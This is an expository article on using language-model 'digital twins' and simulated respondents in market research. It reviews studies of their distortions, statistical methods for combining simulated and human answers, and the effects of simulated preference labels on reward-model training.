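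They call the first pattern insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stay too close to the plain model, which has no personal data. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers differed from the plain model's by 17.5% of the scale and from their own humans' by 25.2%. The standard deviations are better evidence than these distances, because people's answers contain random noise, which increases their distance from any prediction. Even a fairly good twin could therefore be closer to the plain model than to its human.

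The evidence for stereotyping has a similar weakness. The full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' by only 13.2% of the scale, which the researchers read as heavy reliance on demographics. But both kinds of twin came from the same model, and their prompts contained the same 14 facts, so their answers were bound to be similar. The comparison shows that hundreds of additional answers changed the output rather little, but not that the output matched common stereotypes about, for example, women or Republicans.

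Representation bias means that the twins fit some groups better than others. To measure it, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. Moderates may have an advantage partly because twins whose answers cluster around the middle of a scale will be closest to people whose answers do the same.

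The researchers tested for ideological bias by checking whether the twins' answers differed from people's answers in the same direction across unrelated topics. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more favourable to technology, for example showing more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rating targeted online advertising as less intrusive. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that worked on the study, reports that richer descriptions of people can make simulated answers more progressive. If so, adding personal data could make this bias worse.

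The last distortion, hyper-rationality, appeared in questions with a correct answer, which the twins got right more often than the people they represented. It also appeared in choices between products. People choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is also on offer, which marketers call the attraction effect, and they tend to favour a middle option over extremes. The twins showed neither tendency. They strongly preferred the default option in a famous published experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but showed no such preference in a newly designed one. A company that tested its twins only on textbook effects could therefore wrongly conclude that they make human mistakes.

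### Right order, wrong answers

Personal data improved the correlation without improving accuracy, and a small invented example shows how this can happen. Four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. One simulation predicts the same answer for everyone, and another uses each person's data.

| | Real answer | Same answer for everyone | Twin with personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 |
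| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| David | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation | | 0 | 0.99 |

The twins rank all four people correctly, but every answer is too high, so the average error is no smaller than it would be from predicting a 4 for everyone. A company could use these twins to decide whom to contact first, but not to count how many people would answer 5 or more, because the twins put three people in that range and only two belong there.

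One outcome in Peng and colleagues' data comes close to this pattern. On the question of how much people felt a lack of control, the full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

The relationship is exact for squared errors. Writing "spread" for the standard deviation of the answers,

average squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × twins' spread × people's spread × (1 − correlation)

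Correlation affects only the last term, so a twin can rank people well and still give answers that are too high, too low or too close together.

The formula also shows that when the correlation is weak, making twins' answers vary as much as real people's makes them less accurate about individuals. Suppose that people's answers have a spread of 1, the twins' average matches theirs and the correlation is 0.20. Giving everyone the average answer produces an average squared error of 1.0, while twins that vary as much as real people produce 2 × (1 − 0.20) = 1.6. Such twins are more accurate than the average answer only when the correlation is above 0.5.

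The personal data limit how much better models could raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same 500 answers together with other participants' answers to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people in the training data. Personality tests and reasoning puzzles apparently contain little information about whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

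By that standard the twins did fairly well. Without any answers to the new question, they matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people's answers to it. Their accuracy matched that of a model trained on only about 75 people's answers. Language models seem better at predicting who will score higher than at predicting the scores themselves.

### Learning from a person's own choices

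A person's earlier choices of the same kind should be more informative than personality tests. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025) tested this in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, using data from 561 people in Britain who had completed three choice experiments on home heating. One experiment had six tasks, each offering a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, with varying costs, subsidies, maintenance visits and emissions. The other two covered insulation work and ways of paying for a heating system. The data were unpublished, so the models could not have seen them in training.

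DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, predicted choices best, ahead of Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Its average accuracy was 77%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The person's previous choices were the most useful information in the prompt, and adding many other facts could lower accuracy. The researchers also fitted a mixed logit model to the human choices and used it to refine the prompts, which improved predictions of both individual choices and overall choice shares.

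They still judged the models' performance insufficient for practical use. The choice tasks appeared in only one of the survey's two waves, so there is no human retest to compare with the 77%. Another useful comparison would be a simple rule that predicts each person's most frequent choice in the other tasks. The same three types of heating appeared in every task, so someone who had chosen a gas boiler in most tasks would probably choose it again.

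In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on the patient's health and out-of-pocket cost. GPT-4 then predicted 20 new choices with an accuracy of 53% after five examples, 64% after ten and 70.5% after 28, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers describe a plateau after ten examples, though the higher figure with 28 suggests that some improvement continued. Predictions were more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously.

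The researchers had generated these 50 synthetic patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. There is therefore no human retest, and the method of generating the patients determined how consistent their choices were. Cheng and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to that of surrogate decision makers, the relatives and others who decide for patients who cannot. But surrogates have to predict the wishes of real patients, who may be less consistent or may consider things that the experiment left out. The study shows that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern from examples, but not whether it could speak for a particular patient, where much more is at stake.

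#### Twins built from online reviews

Many companies have no survey answers from their customers but can read what those customers write. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. When GPT-5.1 had to choose as one of these members, a search system added that member's most relevant posts to the prompt.

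To test the twins, the researchers found 163 reviews in which a user had compared two versions of a feature and stated a preference, such as one type of panel over another. They gave the model only posts from before the review and had it predict the preference. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, which corresponds to 143 correct predictions, but it also reports 149 correct predictions, which would be 91.4%.

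Both figures are far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the study has no other baseline, human or otherwise. A model that knew nothing about the user would be a more demanding comparison, since some preferences are common among monitor enthusiasts. The study does give examples of less predictable answers, such as a user who preferred a lower resolution to 4K, but that user may have stated the preference in an earlier post. Finding a stated preference is useful, but it is easier than predicting an opinion the person has never stated.

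The twins then chose between 16 pairs of complete monitors. Their 3,200 choices implied that panel type and resolution mattered most and that screen shape hardly mattered. The high accuracy does not apply to these results, because stating a preference about one feature is easier than trading five features against one another. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare these choices with the real users' choices. Price was not among the features, so the experiment also does not estimate willingness to pay.

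### Over-determined personas

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, November 2026) examines how models use the facts they are given about a person. The study used data from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about each participant: their country, nine details such as age, health and household income, and 21 personal values, such as how much they cared about nature or tradition. The models then answered 15 questions that the participant had also answered, on subjects including trust, politics, immigration and climate.

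The researchers used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts, once for people and once for each model. The table splits the variance in answers into the part the persona explains and the rest, scaled so that the total variance of human answers is 1.

| Variation in the answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
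| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The same 31 facts determine the simulated answers much more strongly than they determine people's answers. Some of this is unavoidable, because the model has only the persona to go on, whereas a real person's answers also reflect the rest of their life. The amount of variation the persona explains is more revealing. A simulation that gave the best possible guess for each profile would have a total variation of about 0.192, all of it explained by the persona. One that imitated people faithfully would have a total of 1.000, with the persona again explaining 0.192. Both models are far from both of these benchmarks.

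Less than half of the variation that the persona produces in the models' answers follows the human pattern, so the models are not merely exaggerating real patterns. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, with the answers that the regression predicts for people with the same profile. Squaring these correlations and multiplying by the total variation gives the amount that follows the human pattern, which is roughly 0.30 for Gemini and 0.19 for GPT-5-mini.

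The rest seems to come from the models relying on the wrong facts. They gave the most weight to whichever fact sounded most like the question. For a question about how responsible people felt for reducing climate change, the value placed on nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers. Among real people it accounted for 25%, and country mattered more. A Pole and a Swede who care equally about nature may still answer differently, for reasons unrelated to the values they list.

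As a result, the models' answers correlated with those of the matched person at only 0.28 and 0.26, while the regression trained on other people's answers to the same questions reached 0.44. Noise in the human answers cannot explain why the persona determines human and model answers to different degrees. Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for noise to explain this difference, it would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

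Two further experiments used GPT-5-mini. In the first, asking the model the same question three times produced only 12% as much variation as the persona leaves unexplained among people. In the second, the researchers removed the three most influential facts for each question. The variation explained by the persona fell by about half, but the answers did not become more diverse, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. A person who knows less about someone would usually sound less certain, but a reader could not tell from the model's answers that information was missing.

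Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but the paper advises against using simulated respondents to represent individuals or to study differences within a customer segment. It also cites Florès's analysis of Twin-2K-500, in which accuracy was 76.5% with a person's demographics alone and 75.7% with 500 of their answers.

### When more data did help

The June 2026 study by Kinzinger and Hartmann is the main evidence on the other side. It built twins of 500 people, each from up to 766 of the person's answers to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Three open models, Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-26B and Ministral-3-14B, then predicted each person's answers to 183 other questions.

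Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590. That correlation is three times the average in the Columbia study and high enough to put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. In one setup, adding personal data raised Qwen 3's accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 in the Columbia study. The models' answers varied about as much as people's did, though Gemma 4's varied slightly less.

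Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German data reveal more about each person. The questions were also easier. The researchers randomly divided a single survey into answers for the prompt and answers to predict, so many of the predicted answers were closely related to answers in the prompt. Most concerned facts about work, housing, migration, income and family. A retired person, for instance, will answer many questions about employment predictably. Only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, which made up most of the tests where twins did badly. The panel doesn't include the brand choices that interest marketers, and the researchers report no human retest for its questions.

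The amount of data about a person mattered more than which questions it came from. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing questions at random, and most of the gain came from the first three quarters of the available answers. The extra data helped most on questions where the person's answer differed from the usual one.

With all the data in the prompt, every model was more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a written summary of the person. Summaries lose detail. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six points when asked whether she gets annoyed if others want her attention, but the summary said only that she does not get annoyed. The full record was nearly three times as long as the summary, however, which makes every simulated answer more expensive.

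## Combining simulated answers with a smaller human sample

A company with too few human answers might pool them with simulated ones. Suppose 50% of buyers would choose a product, a language model's estimate is 60%, and the company has 200 human answers. The table shows how sampling error and total error change as the company adds simulated answers. Sampling error is the typical error from chance alone, and total error also includes the model's bias.

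| Simulated answers added | Expected estimate | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 55.0% | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 58.3% | 1.4 points | 8.5 points |
| 10,000 | 59.8% | 0.5 points | 9.8 points |

Adding more simulated answers makes the estimate look more precise but pulls it closer to the model's wrong figure. With 10,000 simulated answers, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 61% and exclude the true value. Pooling can help if the bias is small. If it were 2 points instead of 10, the total error in the last row would be only 2 points, less than the error from using the human answers alone. But the company cannot know how large the bias is without human answers for comparison.

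### Measuring the error and subtracting it

A safer approach uses the human answers to measure the model's error. The model simulates the same 200 people who took the survey, plus 10,000 others from the same population. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, then calculates

estimate = human average + (simulated average for the 10,000 − simulated average for the 200)

If the model overestimates every respondent's score by 10 points, the excess appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. Hullman notes that such estimates are valid even if the model is inaccurate or biased.

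Estimates that combine simulated and human answers can be less precise than the average of the human answers alone. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that the correction adds noise when simulated answers correlate weakly with human ones. If the two sets of answers have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the method to help, as with predictions of individuals.

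Later versions multiply the correction by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the correlation is weak. With a well-chosen factor and unlimited simulated answers, the share of human respondents a researcher can save when estimating an average is

saving = correlation²

The correlation of 0.20 that GPT-4.1's digital twins reached would therefore reduce the number of human respondents needed by 4%, and the 0.59 that Qwen 3 reached on German household data would reduce it by 35%. Halving the number would require a correlation of 0.71.

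### The data-augmentation estimator

Choice experiments estimate several coefficients at once, so they need a more elaborate correction. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, first posted in December 2024, proposes one, the AI-augmented estimator, for conjoint studies.

The researcher starts with m choice tasks that both people and the language model have answered, and n more tasks that only the model has answered. For each task, the features of the options are x, the human choice is y and the simulated choice is z. The method has two steps.

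1. Using the m shared tasks, fit a model g that gives the probability of each human choice, given the features and the simulated choice: g(j) = P(y = j | x, z).
2. For each of the n further tasks, use g to convert the simulated choice into probabilities of human choices. Then find the logit coefficients that maximise

average over the n tasks of [sum over options j of g(j) × log(logit probability of j)]

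Here each task is split fractionally between the options, whereas an ordinary logit fit counts each choice as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose people chose A in 60% of the shared tasks where the model chose A, and in 30% of those where it chose B. A further task in which the model picks A counts as 0.6 of a choice for A and 0.4 for B. If the model picks A in 80% of the further tasks, the estimated human share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54%, whereas simple pooling would move the estimate towards 80%.

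This calculation works even if the simulated choices are badly wrong, because averaging P(y | x, z) over the model's answers always gives P(y | x), the human choice probability. If the simulated choices were unrelated to the human ones, training would make g's output independent of them. The estimator is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges on the coefficients a huge human survey would give as both samples grow.

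This guarantee has conditions. The shared and further tasks must come from the same distribution, the human respondents must come from the population of interest, and g must have the right form. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify the last condition directly. More simulated answers also cannot replace human ones indefinitely, since the variance has two parts:

variance = (a constant ÷ n) + (another constant ÷ m)

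Collecting unlimited simulated choices removes the first part but leaves the second, which depends on how well the m human choices pin down g.

### What the savings measure

The main test used a July 2020 survey in which 1,971 American adults each made five choices between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers excluded people who never chose a vaccine, because many public language models would not decline one, so the results do not cover the most hesitant people. They drew 50 to 200 human choices at random, added 1,000 simulated ones, and compared the coefficients estimated from the combined data with those from the full survey. They repeated this 50 times for each of ten combinations of model and prompt.

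Simply pooling the simulated and human answers usually made the estimates worse. With 50 human choices, pooling them with GPT-4o's answers raised the average error in the coefficients by 13 percentage points, while the augmented estimator lowered it by nearly 16.

The paper's headline saving of 24.9% to 79.8% comes from this study alone, with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 50 human choices. It is the share of human choices saved at equal accuracy:

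saving = (human choices needed alone − human choices used) ÷ human choices needed alone

In a second study, 200 participants each made ten choices about sports cars. Savings in this study ranged from 5.1% to 60.3% across all models and prompts. The table shows the savings for the fine-tuned GPT-4o as approximate numbers of choices.

| Human choices used | Saving, vaccines | Human choices needed alone | Saving, sports cars | Human choices needed alone |
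|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.8% | 248 | 50.3% | 101 |
| 100 | 58.0% | 238 | 27.0% | 137 |
| 150 | 50.2% | 301 | 18.3% | 184 |
| 200 | 24.9% | 266 | 5.6% | 212 |

These surveys are very small. Fifty vaccine choices come from ten people, and 200 come from forty. The laptop survey by Brand and colleagues had 3,600 choices from 300 people. The savings shrink quickly as the human sample grows. With 200 sports-car choices, seven of the ten savings were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

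In the vaccine results, augmented estimates from 50 human choices were about as accurate as those from 200. This is puzzling because, in theory, more human data should improve them. The estimates' quality also depended little on the language model. With 50 human choices, the savings were between 72% and 80% for every model and prompt, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Part of the gain may come from the statistical method rather than the simulated answers. The human-only benchmark is an ordinary logit fit to ten people's choices, which produces erratic coefficients. The small neural network used as g may have smoothed the estimates regardless of what the language model answered. Comparing the estimator with a human-only method that also smooths its estimates, or replacing the simulated choices with random ones, would show how much the language model contributes.

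The paper has since appeared in *Marketing Science*. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) reused the vaccine data to test a successor method. There, methods based on prediction-powered inference sometimes failed completely, with values above 1,000 in a table of percentage errors and interval widths, because the human samples were too small to determine every coefficient.

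### Trust, correct or walk away

These methods assume that a correction is possible. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes checking this assumption first. It separates two sources of error: simulating the wrong people ("wrong WHO") and simulating the right people's answers wrongly ("wrong WHAT").

Suppose half of a firm's customers are young, and 30% of young customers and 50% of older ones would buy a product, so 40% would buy it overall. The simulated panel is 80% young, and 45% of its young members and 50% of its older ones say they would buy, which gives 46% overall. Having too many young people lowers the estimate by 6 points, and exaggerating their interest raises it by 12. If the firm corrects only the age mix, the estimate rises from 46% to 47.5%, further from the true 40%.

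The framework has three main diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Proceed | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Share of the simulated panel that effectively remains after reweighting it to match the customers | Above 10% | Below 1% |
| Stability | Lowest rank correlation between different models' estimates for customer groups | Above 0.80 | Below 0.50 |
| Calibration | Slope of human answers against simulated ones within each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Opposite sign |

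Tigre and Souto are inconsistent about slopes outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5. They treat such slopes as a reason to correct the simulated answers in their summary of the thresholds, but as a reason to abandon them in the text and worked example. They describe all the thresholds as working defaults that they did not validate in their simulations.

Like a correlation, the slope is unaffected when all the answers are too high by the same amount. It is an acceptable 1.4 for the twins of Ana, Ben, Carla and David, so a firm should also compare the averages.

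The human data required depend on the verdict.

| Verdict | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| Walk away | Possibly no survey answers, since poor overlap or disagreement between models is enough |
| Trust | Real answers to the question at hand, in every group that matters to the decision |
| Correct | The same, plus a list of everyone invited to the survey, with their characteristics, their simulated answers and whether they responded |

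The list matters because people who answer surveys may differ from people who ignore them. The correction starts from a predicted answer for everyone invited, then adjusts it using those who responded:

estimate = average over everyone invited of [predicted answer + (real answer − predicted answer) ÷ probability of responding]

The adjustment is zero for people who did not respond. Dividing by the probability of responding gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who did not respond. The simulated answer is only one of the inputs to the prediction. In simulations, the estimate was nearly unbiased if either the model for the predicted answers or the model for the response probabilities was correct. But when only the model for the predicted answers was correct, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 88% of the time.

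In the paper's worked example, a company surveys 200 customers about a cleaning product. The slope is 1.12 for young urban women, 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44, and 0.48 for rural women over 55. The company abandons simulation for the last group. It can correct the simulated answers for the other two if it invited a random sample from its own list of 10,000 customers. It cannot do so if it bought a ready-made panel of 200 people with no record of who declined, even though the diagnostics are identical.

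Tigre and Souto also applied the diagnostics to twins from Twin-2K-500, run on GPT-4.1-mini. For purchases of 40 grocery products, the slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93, and the twins bought 43.1% of the time compared with 44.1% for people, so they fell within the trusted range. The same twins fell outside it on questions that test for errors in reasoning. A result therefore applies only to the kind of question, population, model version and prompt tested. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues likewise found that some models ranked age and education groups correctly on general attitudes to AI but got the levels wrong, and did worse on specific uses of AI at work.

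The paper does not guarantee any savings or set a minimum sample size. It also withdraws an earlier version's correction, in which the estimate of the model's error cancelled out of the formula. The correction had seemed to work because its results came mostly from the average of the human answers.

### Training on a pilot of 74 people

Researchers can also use a small human sample to train the simulator itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 74 of these people and used the tuned model to predict the answers of the other 1,392.

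They scored the results on three measures, all based on each person's discernment, which is their average rating for true claims minus their average rating for false ones. Structural fidelity measures how well the simulation reproduces the relationships between discernment and 12 characteristics, such as age and trust in intuition, and a perfect score is 1. Marginal fidelity compares the overall distributions of real and simulated discernment. Individual fidelity is the correlation between each person's real and simulated discernment.

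| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal, distance in points (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five example people, all claims together | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, answers written as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, answers from an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

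The version with a classifier, a small network that picks one of the possible answers directly, did best on all three axes, but its advantage was clear only in the overall distribution. On the other two axes, its confidence intervals overlapped those of the plain prompt, which used no human answers. The version that wrote its answers as text did worse than the plain prompt on every axis, despite fine-tuning. Each result comes from one training run on one pilot sample.

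Structural fidelity also varied between groups. It was 0.86 among political independents, 0.73 among liberals and 0.40 among conservatives. Among people aged 55 to 69, it was 0.69. The interval for conservatives runs from 0.00 to 0.65, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Conservatives made up about 15% of the respondents, so a pilot of 74 would include only about 11.

Choi and colleagues also tried prediction-powered corrections. The true average rating of false claims was 2.04. The four prompted simulators' averages ranged from 1.77 to 2.06 before correction and were 2.11 or 2.12 after it. The correction moved the worst simulator's average closer to the true one and the other three further away. The nearly identical corrected averages suggest that the correction mostly replaced the simulated averages with the pilot's average, including its sampling error.

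A correction can also fail when the model was fine-tuned on the same people whose answers are used to estimate its error. If the model has memorised those answers, its error appears to be zero, so the correction changes nothing. A researcher who wants to both fine-tune and correct must therefore leave some human answers out of the fine-tuning and use them for the correction.

### A starting guess that real choices override

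A simulated answer can also serve as a first guess. Arcanjo and colleagues ask Qwen3-32B what a traveller would pay to save an hour, then convert the reply into logit coefficients. They use these as the centre of a prior, a distribution that expresses what the researcher believes before seeing any choices. They then update the prior with each real choice, using Bayes' rule.

A simplified calculation shows why the model's guess loses influence. If both estimates follow bell curves, the updated value is their average, with each weighted by 1 ÷ its uncertainty². For example, the model might guess $20 an hour while the traveller's own choices imply $8.

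| Uncertainty of the estimate from real choices | Updated value, guess uncertain by $10 | Updated value, guess uncertain by $0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $14.00 | $19.95 |
| $5 | $10.40 | $19.80 |
| $2.50 | $8.70 | $19.30 |

In the middle column, the guess counts as a fixed and modest amount of evidence, so real choices soon outweigh it. In the last column, the guess is treated as 16 times as certain, and the real choices hardly matter. Such overconfidence is a realistic danger. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for a plausible range around each value, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the method learned well from real choices, so they set the uncertainty themselves.

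Across seven sets of choices, including cars, beer and credit cards, the guesses made the first predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformative prior did. In three of the sets, this advantage disappeared after one real choice.

The researchers also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good starting point. It would need between about 6 and 40 people to match the quality of the model's predicted probabilities. To match its share of correct predictions, it would need at most about 6, except for beer, where it would need about 65. On most datasets, leaving out the user's personal details made little difference, so most of the value came from the model's general knowledge of the product or trip.

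### Small groups, new products and skewed samples

A correction that works for the whole population can make estimates for a group within it less accurate. Suppose a model overstates men's interest in a product by 10 points and gets women's right. The average error is 5 points, and subtracting 5 from everyone leaves men 5 points too high and makes women 5 points too low. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 study by Krsteski and colleagues in which a correction for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 45% but increased it for women by 59%. Correcting each group separately prevents this but requires enough human answers from every group, and simulation was meant to avoid the expense of collecting them.

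A correction learned from human choices between existing product features contains no information about how people value a new feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, undervalued laptop memory and storage but valued a built-in projector at three times the human figure. A company that raised the model's estimates based on the memory and storage results would have made its estimate for the projector even less accurate. The data-augmentation estimator excludes this case by assuming that the shared and further tasks come from the same distribution. A prior can supply a starting value for a new feature, but only real choices that include the feature can correct it.

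The human sample may be skewed. Zhu and colleagues repeated foreign-policy experiments, mainly with GPT-4o, and tested corrections based on partial human samples. Some of these samples deliberately included too many conservatives, men or highly educated people. Adding the simulated difference to the estimate from the partial sample brought that estimate closer to the full human result in only 40.7% of draws. The human answers alone gave better estimates on average.

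Whether a skew in the human sample can be corrected depends on its cause. Tigre and Souto took Americans' ratings of the two main political parties on a scale from 0 to 100, hid some of them, and estimated the average using the remaining ratings and simulated ones. When the chance of a rating being hidden depended only on respondents' recorded characteristics, the average error was less than 0.03 points. When it depended on the rating itself, as it would if people who disliked a party were less willing to answer, the estimates were off by more than 5 points, and almost none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average.

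## Training models on simulated preferences

AI developers also use simulated choices to train other models. Errors in those choices affect how the trained model behaves towards everyone who uses it. When a company instead relies on a poor simulated survey, it gets a wrong estimate, which later sales may expose.

### From comparisons to rewards

Preference training uses feedback data, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that workers typically compare two answers at a time, following detailed instructions. Some projects collect scores or rankings instead, but developers often convert these into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards information about how much better the chosen answer was.

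People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict their labels. This reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. For each labelled pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −ln[exp(reward of chosen) ÷ (exp(reward of chosen) + exp(reward of rejected))]

The reward model's loss is small when it scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. The main language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

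The fraction in the brackets is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is also the logit formula for a choice between two options, with reward in place of utility. As in a choice experiment, the difference between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a binary logit model, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) derives it from the same assumption about the random term that choice modellers make. Developers used the Bradley–Terry model to fine-tune ChatGPT, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

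Training moves a reward model's predicted odds towards the odds in the labels, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. If the labels come from a simulated respondent, the reward model therefore learns that respondent's errors.

Such errors are harder to find in a reward model than in a choice experiment. An analyst who fits a choice model can see that a price coefficient has the wrong sign, whereas a reward model calculates its score from the text with millions or billions of weights. Noise in the labels also matters more for reward models than for estimates of willingness to pay, because developers use the reward itself, and less noise makes the differences in reward larger.

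### Written rules and predicted preferences

Language models can supply labels far more cheaply than people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early test of simulated feedback, put the cost of 1,000 comparisons at about $300 from people and $6 from language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the growth of research on language models as judges to the cost of human data.

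Some of this feedback comes from a language model that checks answers against a developer's written principles for a good answer. A label is correct if it follows those principles, regardless of public opinion. Language models may be better than people at this task. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), models sorting conversations into categories followed detailed definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to substitute their own intuition.

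Other feedback is meant to represent what people prefer. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) used GPT-4 to choose between answers on behalf of well-known people. Such a label is right only if the person would have made the same choice, so the evidence on simulated respondents applies to it directly.

*DSArena* (2026) compared users' choices between data analyses with those of three language models. The users more often preferred visually richer reports, while the models favoured heavier use of tools, formal checks and statistical support. A developer could defend using the models' choices as feedback on statistical soundness, but those choices poorly predict which report users will like.

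Lambert and colleagues warned about synthetic preference data in 2023, when some developers hoped it would remove the need for human labels. They pointed out that little research had examined how well reward models captured values even with human data, and that synthetic labels could move models further from people's original preferences. They cited early signs that training on model-generated text makes models less stable, but did not run an experiment.

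### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. It borrows its numbers from the life-story survey, where people split 71 to 29 on average, and nobody trained a reward model on those choices. Suppose people split the same way between a chatbot's answers A and B. A reward model that fits their labels exactly has a reward gap of

ln(71 ÷ 29) = 0.90

Now suppose a simulated respondent supplies the labels. It always knows which answer the majority prefers, but answers at random 8.8% of the time, as GPT-5.4 did. Half of its random answers are A anyway, so its labels split 95.6 to 4.4, and the gap is

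ln(95.6 ÷ 4.4) = 3.1

The simulated respondent correctly predicts the majority choice, but its labels give a gap more than three times as large as the human labels do. Noise in the human answers explains some of the difference. Without that noise, about 80% of people would choose A, for a gap of 1.4. The simulated labels therefore overstate the real gap by much more than the human labels understate it.

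The simulated labels also lose information about how divided people are. A simulated respondent that always picks the majority's choice, apart from a fixed rate of random answers, gives the same labels whether people are almost evenly split or almost unanimous.

| Human split | Reward gap from human labels | Reward gap from simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 71 to 29 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
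| 90 to 10 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

This can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose one answer has two features that people prefer by 55 to 45 each, another has one feature that they prefer by 90 to 10, and the rewards for features add up. The first answer gets a total reward of 0.4 and the second gets 2.2 with human labels, but they get 6.2 and 3.1 with simulated labels. Real language models are probably less consistent when a choice is close, so the table likely exaggerates the problem.

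Adding noise can close the average gap. *AlpacaFarm* flipped 25% of its simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Doing the same here would change the split from 95.6 to 4.4 to 73 to 27, which is almost the human split. But random flips don't restore the minority's view. Many of the people who chose B have a lasting preference for answers like B, whereas the flipped labels follow no pattern that a model could learn.

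### Minority views and human feedback

Collecting labels from people doesn't guarantee that a minority's view survives training. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. With the standard penalty, the best possible model satisfies

odds of writing A rather than B = starting odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table continues the example, assuming that the model was equally likely to write A or B at the start.

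| β | Share of A after training on human labels | Share of A after training on simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | almost exactly 100% |

The model practically never writes B when the penalty is weak, whether people or a simulation supplied the labels. With simulated labels, B disappears sooner, and a developer who later wants to serve the minority has almost no record of what that minority prefers.

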